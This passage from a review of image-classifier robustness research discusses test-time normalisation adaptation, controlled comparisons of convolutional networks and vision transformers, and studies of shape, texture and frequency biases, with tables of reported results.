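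Later results are mixed. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* put the fixed V1 model at the front of an AlexNet trained on blurred pictures. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, this barely changed performance on pictures with some spatial frequencies filtered out. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 may be a poor area to copy because its cells respond to simple edges and bars, which makes them very sensitive to slight changes in the image. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) kept the general approach but added a model of the processing before signals reach the cortex.

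### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

Most convolutional networks of the 2010s use batch normalisation, which keeps the values in each feature map on a standard scale. The layer subtracts the map's mean *μ* from each value *z* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the network computes *μ* and *σ* from the current batch of pictures. At test time it uses stored values that describe the clean training set, which can be badly wrong for corrupted pictures. Suppose a feature map that detects edges has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and fog halves both. A strong edge with a value of 3 normally becomes +1 after normalisation. In fog its value is 1.5, which the stored statistics turn into −0.5, so later layers receive the value of a weaker-than-average edge. With the correct statistics for fog, the normalised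 value would still be +1.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues corrected the statistics at test time in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They ran unlabelled corrupted pictures through the network, measured the new means and variances, and left all the weights unchanged. Because a few pictures give unreliable estimates, they blended the new statistics (*t*) with the stored ones (*s*):

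$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here *w* is the weight of the new statistics, *n* is the number of test images, and *N* sets how much the stored statistics count. For example, if *N* = 16 and *n* = 8, then *w* is one third.

| ResNet-50 training | mCE, stored statistics | mCE, 8 test pictures | mCE, many test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
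| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting to a single image lowered the ordinary network's mCE to 71.4. When adapted to many images, the ordinary network did better than an unadapted one trained with AugMix, even though the ordinary network had never trained on corrupted images. Adaptation also helped every architecture family among 25 standard ImageNet models, often by about ten points. It did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the largest of these slightly worse. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found large gains from the same correction.

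The method assumes that many test pictures with the same corruption arrive together, and in the experiments every batch had one type of corruption at one severity. That assumption is realistic for a car in a sandstorm or a factory camera with dirt on the lens, but not for a website that receives a noisy photograph followed by a blurred one. The largest batch also covered all of ImageNet's classes. If a camera recorded only dogs for an hour, the statistics could shift for reasons unrelated to corruption. Schneider and colleagues therefore propose reporting adapted scores alongside ordinary ones, since the two apply to different situations.

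Avoiding stored normalisation statistics altogether brings a smaller gain. A ResNet-50 had an mCE of 72.4 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current image, and 72.0 with no normalisation layers. Vision transformers usually have layer normalisation, which also uses only the current image, so comparing a ResNet with a transformer partly compares normalisation methods.

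### Early claims about vision transformers

Soon after vision transformers appeared, several studies reported that they were more robust than convolutional networks, and researchers often credited self-attention for the difference. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found this advantage on corrupted and other unfamiliar images when the transformers had enough pretraining data, and Paul and Chen reached a similar conclusion.

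In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that the models in these studies differed in too many ways besides architecture. A typical study compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a transformer that has about 86 million. The models also differed in training images, length of training and augmentation.

Two of Bai and colleagues' experiments on attacks show that differences in robustness between architectures can be misleading. In the first, the attacker pasted small textured patches onto pictures. A transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but only the transformer had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%. In the second, the attacker made small changes to every pixel, and both networks had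 been adversarially trained. ResNet-50 scored 32.3% and the transformer 40.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, the formula a network applies to its sums, with the transformer's smoother one eliminated the difference.

### ResNet-50 and a transformer with similar training

Bai and colleagues compared how ResNet-50 and DeiT-S handle unfamiliar images. DeiT-S is a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, designed to train on ImageNet alone. They trained both networks for 100 epochs, and the two had almost the same accuracy on clean images. The tests included ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces a photograph's textures but keeps its shapes.

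| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual training | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's training | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best training found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |

(Bai and colleagues label the ImageNet-C values mCE. They are probably plain error rates, because ResNet-50's published mCE is 76.7 and its average error is about 61%.)

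Training explains more of the difference than Bai and colleagues conclude, at least on ImageNet-C. They conclude that it explains little and that self-attention is the key, but in their table, choosing better training for ResNet-50 closed 5.6 of the 9.9 points, more than half of the gap. The remaining 4.3 points may be slightly inflated, because the best training for robustness lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy. On ImageNet-A, better training closed only a third of the gap, but that test set excludes pictures that two ResNet-50s recognised, which puts other ResNet-50s at a disadvantage.

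With the transformer's standard 300-epoch training, DeiT-S was still ahead, but by a smaller margin. A ResNet-101 with about twice as many weights matched its clean accuracy to within 0.3 points. The ResNet's error on ImageNet-C was 45.8%, versus 42.8% for DeiT-S, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 17.6%, versus 19.2%.

The best evidence that architecture affects robustness comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S matched its teacher on clean images but still had an error of 54.2% on ImageNet-C, so imitating a robust network's outputs evidently did not make it equally robust. A DeiT-S distilled from a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3%, well below its teacher's 55.6%.

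Bai and colleagues also attached transformer layers to the front part of a small ResNet. This hybrid did better than a ResNet-50 of similar size on ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet, but worse than DeiT-S. They took this as further evidence that self-attention helps. However, a transformer layer has other components besides attention, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

### Adding a transformer's other parts to a convolutional network

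In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested the other components separately. They trained all the main networks the way DeiT-S was trained, for 300 epochs, and kept their computation close to that of DeiT-S.

They started with four modernised versions of ResNet. All four used depthwise convolution, in which each kernel processes only one feature map. Three changes brought these networks closer to a transformer:

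- The first layer cuts the picture into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of sliding small overlapping kernels across it.
- The kernels in later layers grow from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, so each one covers more of the picture.
- Each block of layers keeps one normalisation layer and one activation function instead of three of each.

The table follows the version that did best.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
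|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| Modernised ResNet | 79.7% | 47.9% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| With patches only | 77.9% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| With fewer layers only | 80.5% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 33.1% |
| With all three changes | 79.2% | 40.9% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8% | 41.9% | 29.1% |

With all three changes, all four versions outperformed DeiT-S on every robustness test, although none of them contains self-attention. Their lead on ImageNet-C was small, between 0.5 and 1.9 points. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the modernised networks roughly matched DeiT-S even before the changes, so the transformer had no clear advantage there at equal clean accuracy.

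Large patches lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 4.0 to 5.8 points, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels brought almost no benefit. Using several small convolutions as the first stage instead of patches gave better results on clean pictures but helped much less on corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues do not establish why large patches help. More of the random noise may cancel out because each output of the first layer sums over 256 pixel positions, compared with 49 in a standard ResNet. This would not explain the gains on sketches.

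Larger kernels generally helped, though with diminishing returns. Removing layers also helped, but only in certain places. In one version, keeping the wrong activation function lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

These results show that a network can be as robust as DeiT-S without self-attention, though attention may still contribute to robustness inside a transformer. Wang and colleagues also tried many combinations and apparently chose the best ones using the same test sets. DeiT-S had no similar search, so the convolutional networks' small lead on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that they are better. Their larger convolutional networks also outperformed a larger DeiT in most tests, but the training recipes differed, so that comparison isn't matched.

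Both studies found that an ordinary ResNet is less robust than DeiT-S even with the same training. They disagree about the cause because Bai and colleagues tested the transformer as a whole, while Wang and colleagues tested parts of its design separately. Wang and colleagues' later results may also explain why the hybrid was less robust than DeiT-S, since its ResNet front end replaced the patches.

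### Comparing each family at its best

Matched training may handicap one architecture by using a recipe that suits another. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised Bai and colleagues for shortening DeiT-S's training and removing some of its regularisation, which made the model much less accurate. They instead compared strong models, each trained with its own standard recipe. All the models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, before training on the usual 1,000 classes.

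Pinto and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers on natural shift, confidence estimates and the detection of unfamiliar classes, and found that neither consistently did better. The convolutional networks included ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers but not self-attention. The comparison is useful for someone choosing a model, but it can't show what caused a difference, because the models vary in both architecture and training.

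They also tested the idea that self-attention finds more reliable features because it can use the whole image. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, for example a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. When a random digit replaced the correct one at test time, every model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. When a random photograph replaced the correct one, accuracy stayed above 95%. Transformers and convolutional networks had both learned to rely on the digit, which was the easier feature, and largely ignored the photograph.

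Pinto and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the background of each picture with one from another picture, of either the same class or a different class. Compared with same-class backgrounds, different-class backgrounds reduced accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXt models, 4.0 to 4.5 points for transformers and 4.5 to 7.0 points for older convolutional networks. Convolutional networks therefore differed more from one another than transformers did from ConvNeXt.

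*Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* shows how one weak model can affect a family's average. On chest X-rays with 16 kinds of corruption, the transformers averaged 0.811 and the convolutional networks 0.794. The convolutional average covers only two networks, ResNet-50 at 0.78 and DenseNet-201 at 0.81. DenseNet-201 matched both transformers with fewer weights than either.

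### Architecture and change over time

Holzinger and Colletti concluded from a study of school portraits from 1905 to 2013 that the inductive bias of convolution can reduce robustness. Their convolutional networks, including ResNets, lost 12.3 to 13.9 points on portraits taken after those in the training set, while vision transformers trained on the same portraits lost 8.0 to 10.1. They argue that convolution helps a network find small, informative details, such as those around the eyes, and that these details are the first to become misleading as fashions change.

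The convolutional networks were still the most accurate on future portraits, at 74.7% to 79.0%, compared with 60.3% to 66.1% for the transformers. A model that starts near the 50% expected from guessing has little accuracy to lose. The large convolutional network started 42.7 points above chance and kept 29.0 of them (68%). The best transformer on future portraits started 26.2 points above chance and kept 16.1 (61%).

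Even the ranking by points lost depends on the early years, when training data was scarce. Among models trained up to 1944, the plain convolutional networks lost 16.7 points on average, the ResNets 16.2 and the transformers 20.3. Holzinger and Colletti also acknowledge that they did not match the model families for capacity. Their results therefore don't show that a strong inductive bias makes a classifier less robust, and with such a small training set the bias seems to have helped.

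### How much remains after matching the training

Wang and colleagues' main experiment gives the clearest estimate of architecture's effect on robustness. With the same training and nearly the same computation, errors on ImageNet-C ranged from 51.2% for ResNet-50 to 40.9% for the best redesigned network, while clean accuracy differed by less than one point. Changing the architecture can therefore reduce error on corrupted images by about ten points, roughly as much as adding AugMix to an ordinary ResNet-50. Little or none of this reduction depends on using self-attention instead of convolution.

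Training affects robustness about as much as architecture does. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, switching from the usual 100-epoch training to DeiT-S's 300-epoch recipe lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 57.9% to 50.3%. An older ResNet with its original training therefore poorly represents convolutional networks in general.

The redesigned networks performed better on paintings and sketches as well as on artificial corruptions. This is some evidence of a more general effect, but neither test involves images from a new hospital, country or camera.

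Architecture can help much more when the designer knows exactly which change to expect. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compared eight networks that classify 3D shapes from sets of points. The three with built-in rotation invariance lost almost no accuracy as the rotations became more severe. Rotations, unlike snow, a new camera or a change in hairstyles, have an exact mathematical description that a designer can build into a network.

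## Texture, shape and frequency preferences as explanations of robustness

Training and architecture both affect how well a network performs on noisy or foggy images, but neither explains why ordinary networks perform so badly on them. A popular explanation is that networks rely on the wrong features. In a picture of a cat, for example, noise obscures the texture of the fur long before it hides the cat's outline. If networks rely mainly on texture and people mainly on shape, people should do better on corrupted images, and a network that learned to use shape should become more robust.

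### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the first part of this explanation with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They made these with style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the surface appearance of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

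The full set has 1,280 pictures from 16 everyday categories, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. Geirhos and colleagues left 80 of them out of the analysis because their shape and texture categories were the same. Four standard networks had classified all the source pictures correctly.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

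$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 of these pictures and gives the shape's category 20 times, the texture's category 60 times and some other category 20 times. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because the measure excludes pictures where the network chose neither the shape's nor the texture's category. A network that gives the shape's category five times, the texture's once and some other category 94 times has a shape bias of 5/6, or 83%, although it recognises one of the two cues in only six pictures.

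Human participants had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people often chose the shape even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and answer by texture.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the pictures are made. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

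### Stylized ImageNet and the claim about robustness

To test whether the preference could change, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly keeps an object's shape but makes its texture useless as a clue to the class.

BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that can use small patches of a picture but not how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on Stylized ImageNet. ResNet-50 reached 79% on the stylised pictures after training on them, so the pictures still contained enough information to recognise most objects.

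Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on stylised pictures alone. They also trained it on stylised pictures and photographs together. The table gives the results, with a standard object detection score in the last column.

| ResNet-50's training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | mCE | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
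| Stylised pictures | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Joint training lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruption types, although the network had never trained on any of them. This was striking because in the same group's earlier experiments, training on one distortion had hardly helped with others. Geirhos and colleagues credited the improvement to shape bias, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures while an object's shape stays relatively stable. They suggested that shape bias also explains why people cope so well with distorted images.

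The paper's own results give reason to doubt that shape bias explains the robustness. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its mCE was slightly worse than that of the network trained on ordinary photographs, and it was no better as a basis for object detection. Both measures improved only when the training set also included photographs. The stylised-only network did better on all three kinds of noise but much worse on some other corruptions. On defocus blur, for example, its corruption error was 89, compared with 75 for ordinary training.

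This network's average error on ImageNet-C was about 61%, roughly the same as the ordinary network's, but its error on clean photographs was much higher, at 40% instead of 24%. Corruption therefore raised its error by about 21 percentage points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network. This smaller increase is compatible with the idea that shape features are less fragile, but the two networks also differed in clean accuracy and in the texture and variety of their training pictures.

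### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks can learn to classify images by shape rather than texture, even though they use small kernels. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks were identical except for scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large ones.

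This suggests that the preference comes mostly from training on ImageNet, and Hermann and colleagues traced part of it to the standard random-crop augmentation, which cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When they trained on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

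Other augmentations raised shape bias further. In the next table, each row adds one change to the training in the row above.

| ResNet-50's training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
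| Augmentation of 75% of pictures, not 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Hermann and colleagues conclude that networks with more shape bias do better on some unfamiliar images, such as sketches. But colour distortion brought 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches while raising shape bias by only 6.3 points. The last three changes in the table raised shape bias by 26 points and sketch accuracy by less than one. Most of the sketches are black and white, so a network that has learned to ignore colour would do better on them whatever its shape bias.

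The training objective affected shape bias less than the augmentation did. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two augmented copies of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary supervised training with the same augmentations produced 40.4%.

The networks also contained more information about shape than they used. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and it identified the shape of a cue-conflict picture 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. A network can therefore have a low shape bias even if it detects shapes, perhaps because its final layers give them little weight.

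### More shape bias without more robustness

If shape bias causes robustness, then increasing it by means other than repainting the pictures should also help. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* using edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that another network extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the contours and remove all the texture.

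They worked with 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. Each network first trained on one kind of altered picture and then on a mix of those and ordinary photographs. For the photographs, they also randomised the style inside the network. Each feature map *X* has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which largely capture the style of a picture, and the method replaces them with random values:

$$\hat X=\hat\sigma\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+\hat\mu$$

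The new standard deviation is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and the new mean between −1 and 1, so the network can't rely on the original style.

All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between photographs and stylised pictures alone. The table shows the number of answers of each kind on 100 cue-conflict pictures and the shape bias calculated from those answers. The last column is the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

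| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

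Training on edge maps gave the network a much stronger preference for shape but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. The most robust network was trained on blends of photographs and stylised edge maps, and it gave fewer shape-based answers than any other network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is a strong form of augmentation and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. They report similar findings with 200 classes and with larger networks, including ResNet-50.

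Some of their comparisons depend on how one measures shape bias. They say that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs, and edge maps did lead to more shape answers (46 against 34). By the original formula, however, stylised photographs produce the stronger bias (94% against 75%), because the network trained on them almost never answered by texture. These percentages are also rough, since they come from only 100 pictures. But by either measure, edge maps greatly increased shape bias without improving robustness, and the blended pictures gave the best robustness with only a moderate shape bias.

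The experiment shows that not every increase in shape bias brings robustness, though shape features could still help in some networks. Edge maps look very different from photographs, and the features a network learns from clean lines may not help much when noise breaks up those lines.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network already contains features that survive corruption. They froze all its convolutional weights and retrained only the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies to its feature maps, using images with the same corruption as the test images. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. Training on the test corruption makes this score invalid as a benchmark result, but the experiment was meant to show what the network had learned. The result resembles the gains from updating normalisation statistics at test time, and it fits Hermann and colleagues'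 finding that networks detect more features than they use.

### Three preferences in 48 networks with one architecture

Shape bias is one of several proposed differences between networks and people. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared three of them across 48 versions of ResNet-50. Earlier studies often mixed architectures, and architecture can affect both a preference and robustness, creating a correlation between them. The 48 networks shared one architecture and used no extra training images, but they were trained differently. Fifteen came from a series of adversarially trained networks, 12 used augmentation, 10 used improved training recipes, and the rest used other methods, including training on stylised pictures.

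Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias with the original cue-conflict pictures. To measure frequency bias, they filtered the ImageNet test pictures so that only the lowest or only the highest spatial frequencies remained, with four different cutoffs *c*, and compared accuracy with that on the unfiltered pictures:

$$\text{frequency bias}=\frac14\sum_{c}\frac{\mathrm{acc}_c}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

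A network that scores 76% on clean pictures and averages 48% on pictures with only low frequencies has a low-frequency bias of 0.63.

The third difference is the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. For people recognising ImageNet objects, this band is about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Networks have wider bands, so noise at more frequencies can disrupt their recognition. Gavrikov and Keuper added noise of different strengths and frequencies to grey, low-contrast pictures and recorded where accuracy fell below a threshold. They described each network's band by its width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise.

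They compared all these measures with accuracy on four groups of benchmarks:

- In-distribution pictures: ImageNet, a version of it with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2.
- Robustness: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A.
- Concepts: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet.
- Adversarial attack: small changes computed for each network.

For each pair, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both quantities and −1 if the orders are reversed.

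No single preference predicted accuracy on all four groups. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy, so the networks most like people in this respect tended to be the worst on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on the concept group but not on the other groups.

A few of the networks show how loose the connection is. The ImageNet-C column averages 19 corruptions because it includes the four meant for tuning.

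| ResNet-50's training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Improved recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
| Noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 44.4% | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Adversarial, moderate budget | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 65.3% |
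| Adversarial, largest budget | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Stylised pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 12.3% |

Three of these networks have a shape bias just above 0.5, yet their accuracy on ImageNet-C differs by up to 22 points. The improved recipe lowered shape bias but raised accuracy on every benchmark in the table.

Unlike the other networks, the adversarially trained ones first improved and then declined in accuracy, both on the concept group and under attack, as shape bias rose, peaking at a shape bias of about 0.5. A rank correlation can miss a curve like this, so Gavrikov and Keuper also inspected the plots. Pooling these networks with the others can create or hide a trend. Some earlier studies had looked only at adversarially trained networks.

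Among the 12 networks trained with augmentation, the published values give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C, a pattern that the overall result obscures. This correlation would be expected if varied augmentation increases both, as Mummadi and colleagues argue. It would also fit the original claim, but the network trained on noise is a clear exception, with a high shape bias and little robustness.

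### Frequency preferences and the limits of correlation

The frequency results were just as uneven. Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias was associated only with greater resistance to adversarial attacks, although the Fourier account of corruptions implies that networks should cope better with noise if they depend less on fine detail. Without the adversarially trained networks, the bias had a moderate positive correlation with every benchmark group except in-distribution accuracy, but networks with similar biases often performed very differently.

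Gavrikov and Keuper were surprised to find that high-frequency bias had a moderate to strong positive correlation with everything except resistance to attack. People can hardly see anything in pictures that contain only high frequencies. The benefit stopped growing, or reversed, once a network could classify a few such pictures, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of them. Accuracy on these pictures measures what a network can do with fine detail alone. The network may still rely mostly on coarse features in a normal photograph, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Fourier account.

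A narrower critical band correlated with higher accuracy on in-distribution and robustness benchmarks but with less resistance to adversarial attack, and the network with the narrowest band was often not the best. The centre of the band did not correlate with results on any group of benchmarks. Peak sensitivity was a poor measure because it was nearly the same for most networks.

The three preferences also can't be treated as one. Shape bias and low-frequency bias were correlated (0.66), but the network trained only on stylised pictures had by far the highest shape bias and a lower low-frequency bias than the ordinary network (0.56 versus 0.63).

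Gavrikov and Keuper say that their collection of networks can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect behind such correlations, partly because the adversarially trained networks differed only in the attacks used in training. They also suspect that some benefits come from quirks of the datasets. For example, a high-frequency pattern that happens to accompany one class could raise accuracy without making the network better at recognising objects. A preference that doesn't predict generalisation on its own might still help in combination with something else.

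The weaker correlations deserve extra caution. The study computed 72 correlations, one for each combination of six measures, four groups of benchmarks and three sets of networks (all of them, the adversarially trained ones and the others). At its 5% significance threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance even if none of the measures were related to accuracy.

### Preference and reliance

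All this work takes the cue-conflict test as a sound measure of texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, with three objections to the test's design. The "texture" in the pictures often includes colours and recognisable parts of objects, so an answer that matches it may not be due to texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network far more evidence for the texture's class. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

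Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from the same 16 categories. This time, people chose from written names instead of icons.

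The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
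| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% when the 6 by 6 shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks mainly rely on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% under the shuffle, so training explains much of this weakness. But EfficientNet, also trained with modern methods, kept only 24%, so training is not the whole explanation.

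These results are compatible with the cue-conflict findings because the two tests measure different things. Cue-conflict tests measure which cue determines a classifier's prediction when shape and texture disagree, while removing texture measures how much its accuracy depends on texture. A classifier that could identify every object from shape alone or from texture alone, but always predicted the texture's class when the two disagreed, would have a shape bias of 0% and still lose no accuracy when texture was removed.

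The suppression test also partly measures general robustness. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did in all four conditions, including 17% when global shape was disrupted, compared with 3% for people. This is probably because people can make better use of whatever information is left, not because the network relies more on global shape than they do.

The treatments also differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A larger loss under shuffling is therefore partly due to the stronger treatment. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge could affect a network for reasons unrelated to shape. They also chose most of the pictures because an ordinary ResNet-50 had classified them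 with high confidence, so the pictures may not be typical photographs.

Part of the dispute is about definitions, because some of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture is local shape under Burgert and colleagues' definition. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues use texture to mean fine surface detail and repeated patterns, so the outline of a single bottle would be local shape.

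The new results weaken one common interpretation of texture bias, that a network only adds up evidence from many small patches, as a BagNet does. Such a network should lose little accuracy when larger pieces of the image change places. ResNet-50's fall to 28% suggests that it also uses the arrangement of neighbouring parts, unless the artificial edges caused most of the loss.

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Reducing texture hurt performance most on the aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing areas are recognisable largely by their texture. Most of the medical tasks depended heavily on colour. Because the architecture was the same throughout, these differences support Hermann and colleagues' view that a network's preferences come mostly from its data.

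### Transformers and vision-language models

There is little controlled evidence for the common view among researchers that self-attention makes vision transformers more shape-based than convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with self-attention over a small neighbourhood. With the same training settings, the shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. This comparison doesn't show what attention over the whole image would do. In Burgert and colleagues' test, however, a standard vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, despite having more than three times as many weights.

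Designing networks to resemble the primate visual system more closely didn't reliably increase shape bias. Hermann and colleagues tested three such networks and measured shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

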